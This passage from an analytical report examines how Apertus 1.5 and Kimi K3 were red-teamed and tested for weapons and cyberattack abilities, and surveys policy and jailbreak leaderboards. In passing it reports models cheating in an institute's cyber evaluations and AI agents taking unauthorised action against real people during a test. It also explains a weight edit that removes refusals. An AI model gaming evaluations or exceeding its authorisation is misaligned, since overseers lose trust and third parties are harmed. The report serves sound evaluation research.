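| HarmBench, harmful requests answered | 26.5 | 1.6 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 39.2 |
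| WMDP, correct answers | 53.5 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.1 |

The smaller Apertus complied with only 1.3 percent of HarmBench's direct requests, but with 31.5 percent of those wrapped in a human-written jailbreak. The overall figure of 26.5 percent implies that about five in six attempts were jailbreaks. The developers did not use HarmBench to guide the training, so the score probably fairly reflects how the model responds to unfamiliar attacks. In a test of jailbreaks that use images, attacks succeeded 38 percent of the time against the smaller model, 28.5 percent against the larger, and 18 percent against a Google model with 12 billion weights.

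Meanwhile, the guardrails increasingly blocked legitimate requests. On a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent over the later stages of training. Some of these requests should be refused, so the rise is more informative than the final rate.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability, not their training to refuse. The HarmBench results support the claim that refusal training is not the main defence, but the WMDP results give less support to the claim that the models' ability is limited. WMDP tests knowledge, and refusals do not affect its scores, just as they did not affect Falcon's rank on the leaderboard. The larger Apertus scores about the same as Llama 3.3, and the smaller one scores higher than Qwen3.5. However, WMDP is multiple choice, and recognising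 the right answer is much easier than writing instructions that work. Only a test of writing such instructions could show whether the models lack the ability that misuse requires.

### Copies without refusals

For that test, the developers copied every version they were considering for release and edited the copy's weights to remove refusals. For Apertus 1.0 they had relied on jailbreaks, which sometimes fail to get around refusals, whereas editing the weights affects every answer.

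They used a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. It takes the difference between the model's average internal values on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and scales it to a length of 1. The result is a direction $r$ that accompanies refusal. The method then replaces each matrix of weights $W$ that adds to those internal values with

$$W'=W-r\,r^{\top}W$$

Because $r^{\top}r=1$, the product $r^{\top}W'$ is zero, so the edited matrix cannot move the internal values in the refusal direction for any input. Its effect in other directions is unchanged. Stripping raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers ($w$ in the formula $h=wu$) to nearly 1, so testers can directly observe the uplift of those answers, $u$.

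This is the right thing to measure for a model whose weights will be public, and no other developer of a national model discussed so far is known to have done it before release. But someone could make a more dangerous model than a stripped copy by fine-tuning the weights on chemistry papers or malicious code, which might add knowledge that removing refusals does not. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for testing models that users can modify. Xu and colleagues do not report testing a version fine-tuned in this way, so their results are better read as a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could get from Apertus.

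### The manual tests

The developers questioned the release candidates by hand, and also questioned the stripped copies on subjects where they expected malicious users. With the ordinary models, they posed as someone with a harmless interest and kept up the pretence over several turns and conversations. This is closer to how a determined attacker would behave than the single questions used in the counter-terrorism pilot that ranked Falcon3. The developers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, because it has comparatively little training text but is fairly widely spoken in Switzerland.

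For CBRNE weapons, Xu and colleagues imagined a moderately skilled attacker who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. The stripped copies supplied realistic-looking recipes, but none of those examined contained enough information on its own to assemble a weapon at home or added anything to what is available on the web. They attributed the failures to "concept collapse", apparently a tendency to merge related ideas.

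They compared the answers with the results of a shallow web search. This is a demanding standard for claiming that a model is safe, because an answer that adds nothing to a quick search also adds nothing to a thorough one. Still, an incomplete recipe might save time for someone who can fill the gaps from other sources, and judging how hard those gaps are to fill requires a weapons chemist.

The scenario leaves out biological weapons, which take special equipment to make, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are very hard to obtain and assemble. Xu and colleagues consider tests for these weapons important for the most advanced models but not a priority for a medium-sized one. That is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons but less convincing for biological ones, because the scenario excludes people who already have access to a laboratory, and missing information may be their main obstacle. They would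 probably have scientific training, though, and would gain little from Apertus, whose first version did only slightly better than chance on graduate-level science.

The results on other subjects were mostly reassuring, but the standards varied. Neither the release candidates nor the stripped copies gave useful information on military or insurgent techniques. For covert propaganda, the developers found that free online detectors could recognise the models' texts as machine-written. This is weak evidence of safety, since few people run what they read on social media through a detector.

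The developers used scenarios drawn from Swiss Supreme Court rulings to test whether the model would help with sexual abuse, including of children. Apertus 1.5 refused more often than its predecessor, and the stripped copies were no more compliant than other stripped models of the same size. Comparing a model with what abusers can already download is a reasonable way to judge the effect of one more release. But if every developer does this, each can point to the models already published, and no one ever decides whether the general level of risk is acceptable.

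The models were weakest in Serbian. They refused weapons requests less often, did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice, and were less reliable at rejecting a false suggestion that a private person had been sued. The developers decided that none of these problems should block the release. For health advice and defamation, one reason was that they found other common open-weight models did worse.

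The smaller model has another problem with Serbian. Its automatic score for translation from English into Serbian in Cyrillic fell to 8.2, from 54.9 for Apertus 1.0, while its scores for most other languages changed by only a few points. The model may just be writing in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. But the finding on refusals matters beyond Serbian, because the test used Serbian to represent hundreds of other languages in the training data, and people who want to evade the guardrails can try as many of them as they like.

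### A company and two federal laboratories

The three outside testers received the stripped copies as well as the release candidates.

| Tester | Organisation | Task | Result that Xu and colleagues attribute to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland | Private security company, formerly SCRT | Cyberattacks | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models |
| Cyber-Defence Campus | Part of the defence procurement office, armasuisse | Overall risk | None given separately |
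| Spiez Laboratory | Part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection | CBRNE weapons | None given separately |

Orange Cyberdefense also found that the models did not follow exact output formats well enough to automate an attack, which requires other software to read the models' commands. This fits the developers' own tests, in which the smaller model often issued one command where several were needed. The larger model did better, handling 70.1 percent of single-step tool tasks correctly, compared with 71.6 percent for Llama 3.3. The developers did not test the multi-step tool use that an automated attack would require.

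Some of this protection may not last. Apertus 1.5 cannot reason step by step and use tools at the same time, and it often gives false answers to short factual questions. These faults presumably make it less useful to attackers, but Xu and colleagues list them among the first things to fix in the next version. Ordinary users have good reason to want these fixes. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. If limited ability is the main defence, the model needs to be tested again after each successful improvement.

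Spiez Laboratory was the best qualified of the three to judge a weapon recipe. It works on international arms control treaties for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and runs six testing centres accredited by the Swiss Accreditation Service. Its staff could presumably tell whether a missing step would stop an attacker or only delay them briefly. Yet Xu and colleagues report only that the laboratory had access. The developers themselves concluded that the recipes were harmless, and readers cannot tell whether Spiez agreed, disagreed or ran out of time.

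The Cyber-Defence Campus had the broadest task. The defence department founded it in January 2019 to link the department with industry and universities, according to CYD Campus' *Threats and impacts of generative artificial intelligence on cyber security*. CYD Campus' *Security Testing and Expertise* (2026) names hidden backdoors and insecure training data among the risks of AI systems, neither of which is in the developers' list of manual tests. Xu and colleagues report in an appendix that the Campus, like Orange Cyberdefense, evaluated the models' offensive cyber abilities. They judged that none of the reported findings increased the risk, but did not describe the Campus's findings.

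The Campus already had ties to the project. Its parent, armasuisse, had paid for part of the research into chemical terms in Apertus's training data. Researchers from HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a university of applied sciences, contributed to Apertus 1.5 and advised on it, and the university had also worked with the Campus on its study of generative AI. HES-SO Valais-Wallis's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Models to Abuse* describes another project, in which the university planned to red-team language models to support the Campus's work. These ties make a test easier to arrange, because the people involved already know whom to contact, but they also make it less independent than the phrase "third-party evaluators" suggests. Orange Cyberdefense, which sells security services and training and may see AI developers as customers, has no apparent tie of this kind.

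None of the three testers appears to have published anything about Apertus. *Annual Report Cyber-Defence Campus 2025*, the most recent yearly review from CYD Campus, covers the year before the release, so a later one may include more. For now, the public has only one tester's findings, which the model's developers reported in two sentences.

### The engineers who also had early access

A month before release, a larger group of outsiders, with about 50 engineers and other experts from 15 organisations, began checking whether the weights would run properly on their systems. This work led to repairs, and Xu and colleagues describe it in much more detail than the safety tests.

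The company OnPrem.ai investigated a fault in the larger Apertus 1.5 model, which sometimes kept writing after calling a software tool and made up the tool's reply. OnPrem.ai traced the fault to a configuration error and confirmed that the corrected configuration worked in the release candidate. Another company, Infomaniak, contributed code for processing images and audio, and the developers found and fixed an error in it during their review.

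Early access therefore gave outsiders real influence over Apertus 1.5. They found faults that the developers had missed, early enough for these to be corrected, and the developers thanked them by name. Xu and colleagues mention no change resulting from the safety testers' work. Perhaps those testers found nothing that needed fixing, but a safety finding can also be harder to act on than a wrong setting, because the remedy may be to retrain the model or not to publish it.

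### What the developers kept private

The developers did not publish the criteria for their manual tests, because the criteria could help someone with bad intentions. As with Apertus 1.0, they also did not say how many prompts they used, although that number would hardly help an attacker. Without it, nobody can calculate how often a model could give a dangerous answer and still pass, a calculation that was possible for the counter-terrorism pilot. The developers could also safely state how long each outside tester had and whether the tester was free to publish.

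A fuller report on the manual review is available on request. The developers' safety and security lead wrote a recommendation to accompany it, and the project drew on both documents when deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders cannot see whether the developers had decided in advance what result would stop a release, or whether any earlier candidate failed.

To their credit, Xu and colleagues list what they did not finish. They had planned to run INTIMA, a benchmark on emotional attachment to chatbots, but could not integrate it in time. They left out their manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they were not sure the tests measured the right thing, so only a few HarmBench questions cover the subject. They did not test legal, financial or electoral advice. These gaps matter less than gaps in weapons testing would, but they show that the developers were willing to release the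 model before finishing every planned test.

*Apertus v1.5*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has since graded the training-data summary that the developers published under the AI Act. The lab gave the summary 54 percent for transparency and 61 percent for usefulness. It noted, for instance, that the summary discloses that the developers used web crawlers but gives no details of how. But as with Apertus 1.0, no outsider appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation since the release.

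### Proposals for wider access

The companies that build the most capable closed models also admit outside testers before release, usually on their own terms. Charnock and colleagues argue that these testers often get too little access, information and time, and propose a common scale for describing what testers receive.

At the first level, testers get black-box access and basic information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. At the second, they get grey-box access, including fine-tuning on their own data, and more detail about training and internal tests. At the third, they get white-box access and full internal reports. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit models much more capable than their predecessors, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

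Apertus 1.5 does not fit neatly into any of these levels. Charnock and colleagues include copies without safety training among the things a developer might let testers query, and the stripped copies come close to that. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the safety testers received the weights, which would have let them do anything the third level allows, or used a chat window, which would have given them black-box access. The 15 organisations that checked deployment did have the weights.

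Testers can get more information about Apertus than they could about almost any commercial model. Charnock and colleagues count a detailed breakdown of the training data as the fullest kind of disclosure, because it helps testers guess what a model may have learned. Anyone can obtain such a breakdown for Apertus 1.0, on which version 1.5 builds. The Spiez chemists could have looked up which weapons-related terms occur in the data, and in which languages, then chosen their questions accordingly.

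How long Spiez had to test the model is probably the most important unknown. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious faults, using tools they already have. With more time, they can design new tests, adapt old ones and repeat those that failed. Spiez, which has spent decades working on chemical agents, would need some of that time to learn how to question a language model. The engineers who checked deployment had a month, roughly what the code recommends. If Spiez also had about a month, silence about its findings would be more reassuring than if it had three days.

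Companies limit access mainly because testers might leak trade secrets or the model itself, and because supporting testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, secure interfaces and a dedicated contact person can largely solve both problems. Leaks are much less of a concern for an open-weight model. Unless the model had failed its tests, a leak of Apertus 1.5 in June would only have brought its publication forward by a few weeks. Developers would want to keep the weights of a failed model private, and limiting access to a small group of testers with secure computers is a modest precaution against such a leak.

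A modest model like Apertus might need only the first level under the scale's criteria. But nobody can withdraw published weights, and the developers of an open model give up little by sharing them early, so they have good reason to offer the third level routinely, including permission to fine-tune the model on dangerous material under secure conditions.

### State expertise by invitation

Switzerland had its national model examined by weapons and cyber specialists at two laboratories that already existed for other purposes. Both belong to the defence department, so they may have had access to secret knowledge that no university could use. Other countries with national models have similar bodies. Sweden's defence research agency, for example, employs specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI Sweden could in principle have asked them to try GPT-SW3 during the ten months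 when access was restricted.

The arrangement falls between outside scrutiny and state testing. The laboratories are government bodies, but they took part at the developers' invitation, and apparently no law or public order assigned them the task. The developers chose them, controlled when they got access and reported the outcome. If Spiez Laboratory had objected to the release, the developers could have gone ahead anyway, and the public might never have learned of it.

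This seems to have worked because the developers wanted to know what the tests would find. They designed their tests assuming that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and they let outsiders test the same modified copies. A developer that was more rushed or expected bad results could choose not to invite outside testers without breaking any rule. A government could change that at little expense by instructing its laboratories to examine each new version of a model it pays for and to publish at least a short statement of what they tested and concluded.

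The Apertus developers plan to release new weights at least twice a year, and CSCS promises steadily expanding capabilities. Nothing they have published commits the two laboratories to testing the next version, or the developers to waiting for the results.

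## Kimi K3 and what two state institutes measured

On 23 July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a commercial model from China's Moonshot AI. Although Kimi K3 is not a national model, it is a useful comparison because the two institutes examined it just before its weights became public and reported the results themselves. The Swiss state laboratories that examined Apertus left its developers to report the laboratories' findings.

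Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes' report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared a week after the release and four days before that deadline. Moonshot has since published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

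The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how Moonshot hosted the model. They mention no special access, so they presumably sent it prompts over the internet as a customer would. On Tlaie and Farrell's scale, that is black-box access, which is less than AI Sweden gave its invited testers in 2023, when it shared model weights with them.

### From a crash to control

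One test measured how well the model could write exploits, which turn a flaw in a program into something an attacker can use. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that earlier tests counted crashing a program as success, although the hard work comes after that. Their benchmark gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and records how far it gets with each. The lowest levels are getting the flawed code to run and then to crash. At higher levels, the model can read and change the program's memory at will and redirect what the program does next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like.

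Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June and scored 24 percent. The strongest American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. By the rule of three, a model that fails 41 times in a row could still succeed on up to about 7 percent of similar tasks.

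The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a general scale of cyber ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have sat different tests. In the simplest version, a model of ability $a$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=10^{(a-d)/400}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 10 times out of 11 when its ability is 400 points higher. Other models' positions on the scale come from many tasks in several areas, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone, so it gives little information about skills such as breaking encryption or attacking websites.

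### An attack in 32 steps

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
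| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | None | 6 and 7, for the best two |

Kimi K3's average includes one attempt that reached the end, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a rate of 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90 percent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of this length cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with two of Anthropic's models. At those prices, 22 runs would cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

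A real network would be harder to attack because nobody defended the simulated one, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure an attack could succeed. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who would block the next 21. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

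AISI has found that models often achieve more when testers give them more computing power, so an attacker who used more tokens than the test allowed might get further than step 17. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The joint assessment does not mention whether anyone checked Kimi K3's attempts for cheating.

### The gap that matters for an open-weight model

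The institutes found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models. To see the most that each of those models could do, they tested them without the system-level safeguards that apply when the public uses them. Kimi K3's own guardrails did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network, so anyone could get roughly the same performance from it as the institutes did.

The comparison with GLM-5.2 is therefore more useful for judging whether to publish the weights, since attackers could already download that model. Kimi K3 got six steps further on average and completed the attack once, which GLM-5.2 never did. Kimi K3 was thus a real advance on what was freely available, even though it looks weak in the better-known comparison.

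AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and it regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI made the current estimate before it tested Kimi K3. If it still holds, companies have less than a year to fix the weaknesses that today's best closed models can find.

### Dangers left untested

The joint assessment covers only cyberattacks, with no results on biological or chemical weapons, terrorism or propaganda. CAISI's earlier assessment of GLM-5.2 was broader. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. CAISI published no results from these tests for Kimi K3.

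The institutes also did not report on a fine-tuned copy or one with its guardrails removed, which they could hardly have made without the weights. Removing the guardrails would probably have added little to the cyber results, because they barely interfered with those tests, but a weapons test would have required it, as with Apertus 1.5.

AISI said in July that it would run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. In AISI's published comparison of open and closed models, these tests included 70 short tasks, 18 of them for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security and eight for experts with ten or more years' experience. AISI's list of posts as of 25 November contains no follow-up, though it may have published one elsewhere or kept it private. The two institutes updated their joint page on 12 August without saying what they had changed.

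In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that fine-tuning could undo the protection. No comparable public result exists for Kimi K3.

### What outsiders did with the same model

Outsiders could have run a good part of the assessment, because one of the institutes' two main tests, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Z.ai used it in August to assess its next model, GLM-5.3. Anyone who can afford the computing can repeat the institutes' work on Kimi K3 and check the 32 percent figure.

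The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3. Its undated *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes running the model on the company's own systems. That takes substantial hardware, because even at half a byte per weight, the model's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than one graphics processor can hold.

Irregular used three sets of tests. On the easiest, made up of short technical tasks, Kimi K3 solved several challenges, including forging certificates and breaking into a browser. The second set, CyScenarioBench, requires attacks in several stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it, and closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to record a verified success on it. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, the hardest set, where models look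 for unknown flaws in real software.

These results agree with the institutes' on the main points. Kimi K3 is clearly better than GLM-5.2, particularly at keeping a long attack on track, and the best closed models are better still. Irregular also tested some things the institutes did not, such as attacks on encryption. But it reports most of its findings in words and does not give the number of tasks or successes, so readers can check less than they can with ExploitBench.

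*How good is Kimi K3 for cybersecurity?*, by MindFort, another security company, rates the model more highly. On MindFort's own benchmark, Kimi K3 ranks between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In April, AISI had called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested. The tests differ too much to tell which ranking is right, but a reader who saw only one could judge the danger quite differently from a reader who saw only the other.

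### What the states had that others lacked

Specialist staff explain part of AISI's advantage, but Irregular and Carnegie Mellon evidently have specialists too. AISI benefits more from having tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and being able to give a new model the same tasks as the old ones. Without that record, it could not have measured in months how far open models lag. A company that tests a model once for a blog post usually has less to compare it with.

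Private test environments guard against contamination, because a model is unlikely to have been trained on AISI's private network. But readers have to trust AISI on the 17-step result, while they can check the ExploitBench score themselves.

The institutes could also test American models with their safeguards off, which requires the companies' cooperation. An ordinary customer would have run into refusals and might have underestimated those models, making Kimi K3 look closer to them in capability than it was. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, adding to its existing ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies can give private testers the same access, but they can refuse them more easily than they can refuse a government.

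Secure premises are a less certain advantage. AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described how it had tightened its security and what remained to be done. If a national institute can lose control of a test, a university group probably can too. Open weights make such incidents easier to avoid, because a tester can run the model on computers with no internet connection.

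The institutes are not entirely neutral. The joint report compares American and Chinese models, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which would welcome a wide American lead. Still, Irregular's findings are consistent with the report's.

### Classified tests under the June order

Secret knowledge is the clearest advantage a state has over other testers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

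Secret questions prevent contamination and can also draw on weaknesses that the government does not want to reveal. But the assessment of Kimi K3 mentions only public and private benchmarks, so there is no sign that it drew on such weaknesses.

Under the same order, developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out interpreting this provision as authority to require a licence or approval before release.

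The order also called for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with companies that choose to join, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. A state that cannot stop a model's release can still use what it learns to protect the systems the model might attack. Outsiders can report flaws too, but they cannot easily organise repairs across a country's networks.

### Open models and the American framework

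The officials who drew up the voluntary scheme then left out open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported this on 4 August, citing several people briefed at White House meetings that day. According to these sources, the framework defines a covered model as closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

The position began to shift the next day, when Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meetings had said that adding open models was under consideration. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they matched the best closed models. There is no known public confirmation that this has happened. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing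 AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still secret in September, so outsiders would find it hard to verify any change to it.

The White House did not explain the exclusion. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, suggested that a safety review achieves little when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. It also suggested that the government probably wanted more American open models to compete with China's. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that treating both kinds of model alike would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

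The point about safeguards is a good reason not to spend 30 days testing refusals, but it doesn't justify skipping ability tests before release, when a bad result could still keep the weights private. The classified process is meant to test ability. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most.

Including open models in the framework would still not have brought in Kimi K3, because the framework depends on companies that want to cooperate with the American government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion applies to reviews before release, and no reported part of it prevents CAISI from testing released models, as it did in July.

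### A finding without a veto

Moonshot published the weights after the assessment. The institutes had not publicly asked for a delay, so it is unclear from this case whether a worse result would have led to one. They had no legal power over a Chinese company, and even an American developer could have declined to take part in the voluntary scheme. Like the ETH Zurich group that audited K2 Think, the two institutes could publish their findings and hope that somebody would act on them.

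If Z.ai's own figures are right, the wide gap that the institutes measured in July had largely closed by 14 August, three weeks after the assessment. On that day, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the developer's results for GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, the model came behind only two of the others that Z.ai had tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, with 84.5 percent.

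At that point, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai chose this restriction itself, and while it lasted, both state testers and outsiders needed the company's permission to check the results.

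## Which models are tested and who has the means to test

Two state institutes and at least two security companies examined how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. No national model is known to have had as many specialists examine it for a single danger. Anyone may test a model once its weights are public, but someone still has to choose it from hundreds and have the means to test it.

### The models in the large comparisons

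Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that leading models differ greatly in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models did worst. The tracker appears to be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an American AI security company. Gray Swan publishes 78 reports there, each on one model, and wrote 17 benchmarks for them. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

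Gray Swan has measured how well the safeguards of 54 models withstand jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The newest reports, from November 2026, all cover closed models from these two companies. A national model among the 54 has an outside result on chemical and biological weapons, which most of the earlier cases lacked, but that result covers only its safeguards.

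Gray Swan also does business with the developers it measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its security platform, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. The company has an independence policy, but its test questions are private, so outsiders cannot check the scores by repeating the tests.

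Artificial Analysis, which had already measured the ability of K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon, launched a safety index of 56 models a day before Whitehead's report. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons, self-harm and child safety, but leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

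Artificial Analysis simulates a motivated attacker by running open-weight models on local computers, without the filters a service provider might add. Such an attacker would also remove the models' refusals, so the index is a better guide to what ordinary users can get than to what an attacker could.

Smaller comparisons make it possible to count the national models exactly. In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking. All four models are closed, so the comparison included no open-weight national models.

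The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave eight companies grades from C+ to D− on 35 indicators, from risk assessment to information sharing. The next edition graded nine companies, none higher than C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Much of each grade is based on a developer's policies and governance, which can be assessed without graphics processors, so the cost of computing can hardly explain why universities and state institutes are missing from the 2025 list.

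State testers also favour famous models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026 on the four most popular AI platforms, which it chose from usage statistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO got feasible attack plans from each in under 12 hours.

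| Comparison | What the testers included | National models |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
| GAO, spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | None |
| Tech Against Terrorism pilot, July 2026 | 27 models, 23 of them open-weight | Falcon3 |
| FAR.AI leaderboard, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |

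The counter-terrorism pilot included Falcon3, which tied with Claude for first place, because the testers looked well beyond the most popular systems. The other three comparisons cover only leading companies and their products.

### Why testers choose other models

The GAO's criterion makes sense for a tester that wants to protect as many people as possible, since a fault in ChatGPT affects far more users than a fault in Apertus. Artificial Analysis wants to help customers choose a model, so it has reason to include the models customers are likely to consider. Novelty also affects which models are tested. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, maintains a public dashboard of test results. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced that the newly released Gemini 3 Pro led on most measures of ability but trailed on safety, and that Claude Opus 4.5, also new, was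 the safest of the frontier models. A result for a Swiss model of middling ability would have interested far fewer readers.

Testers who worry about catastrophic harm have a more principled reason to look elsewhere. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which tracks model families such as GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, plots each model's capability score $c$ against its safety score $s$. It places model $i$ on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if there is no other model $j$ with

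$$c_j>c_i\quad\text{and}\quad s_j<s_i$$

A modest national model will nearly always fall short of this frontier, because some other model is both more capable and less safe. An attacker free to choose would use that other model, and a tester with a fixed budget has reason to spend it there. Participants in a discussion among state institutes, summarised by AISI, also stressed that evaluators have limited money, staff and time and must set priorities.

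The case for passing over national models is weaker for people who do not choose their model. A resident of Abu Dhabi who opens the TAMM app for public services gets Falcon H1, however it ranks internationally. A government that puts its own model into such an app has a stronger interest in testing it than anyone abroad does. The case will also weaken as national models improve. Leaving out K2 Horizon is much harder to justify than leaving out GPT-SW3 was.

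Tests of foreign models can partly cover the national models built on them. Monitoring of model families showed Qwen's risk scores for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rising early and then falling. K2 Think was built on Qwen 2.5, so such results provide some evidence about its base model, but MBZUAI then trained it to reason step by step. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reasoning models are far more capable than others but about equally safe, so a reassuring result for the original Qwen might understate the risk from K2 Think.

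Gray Swan's public contests can avoid the preference for famous names because the company pays people to break models without telling them which model they are attacking. In one set of figures, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. That averages about 219,000 attempts per model, compared with about 92 in the counter-terrorism pilot. At that volume, a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 22 times.

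An obscure national model would get as much attention in such a contest as a famous one if someone entered it, but Gray Swan chooses the models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. A large number of testers also seems to be less useful than it sounds, since only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, ever succeeded in jailbreaking a model.

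### What an independent evaluator needs

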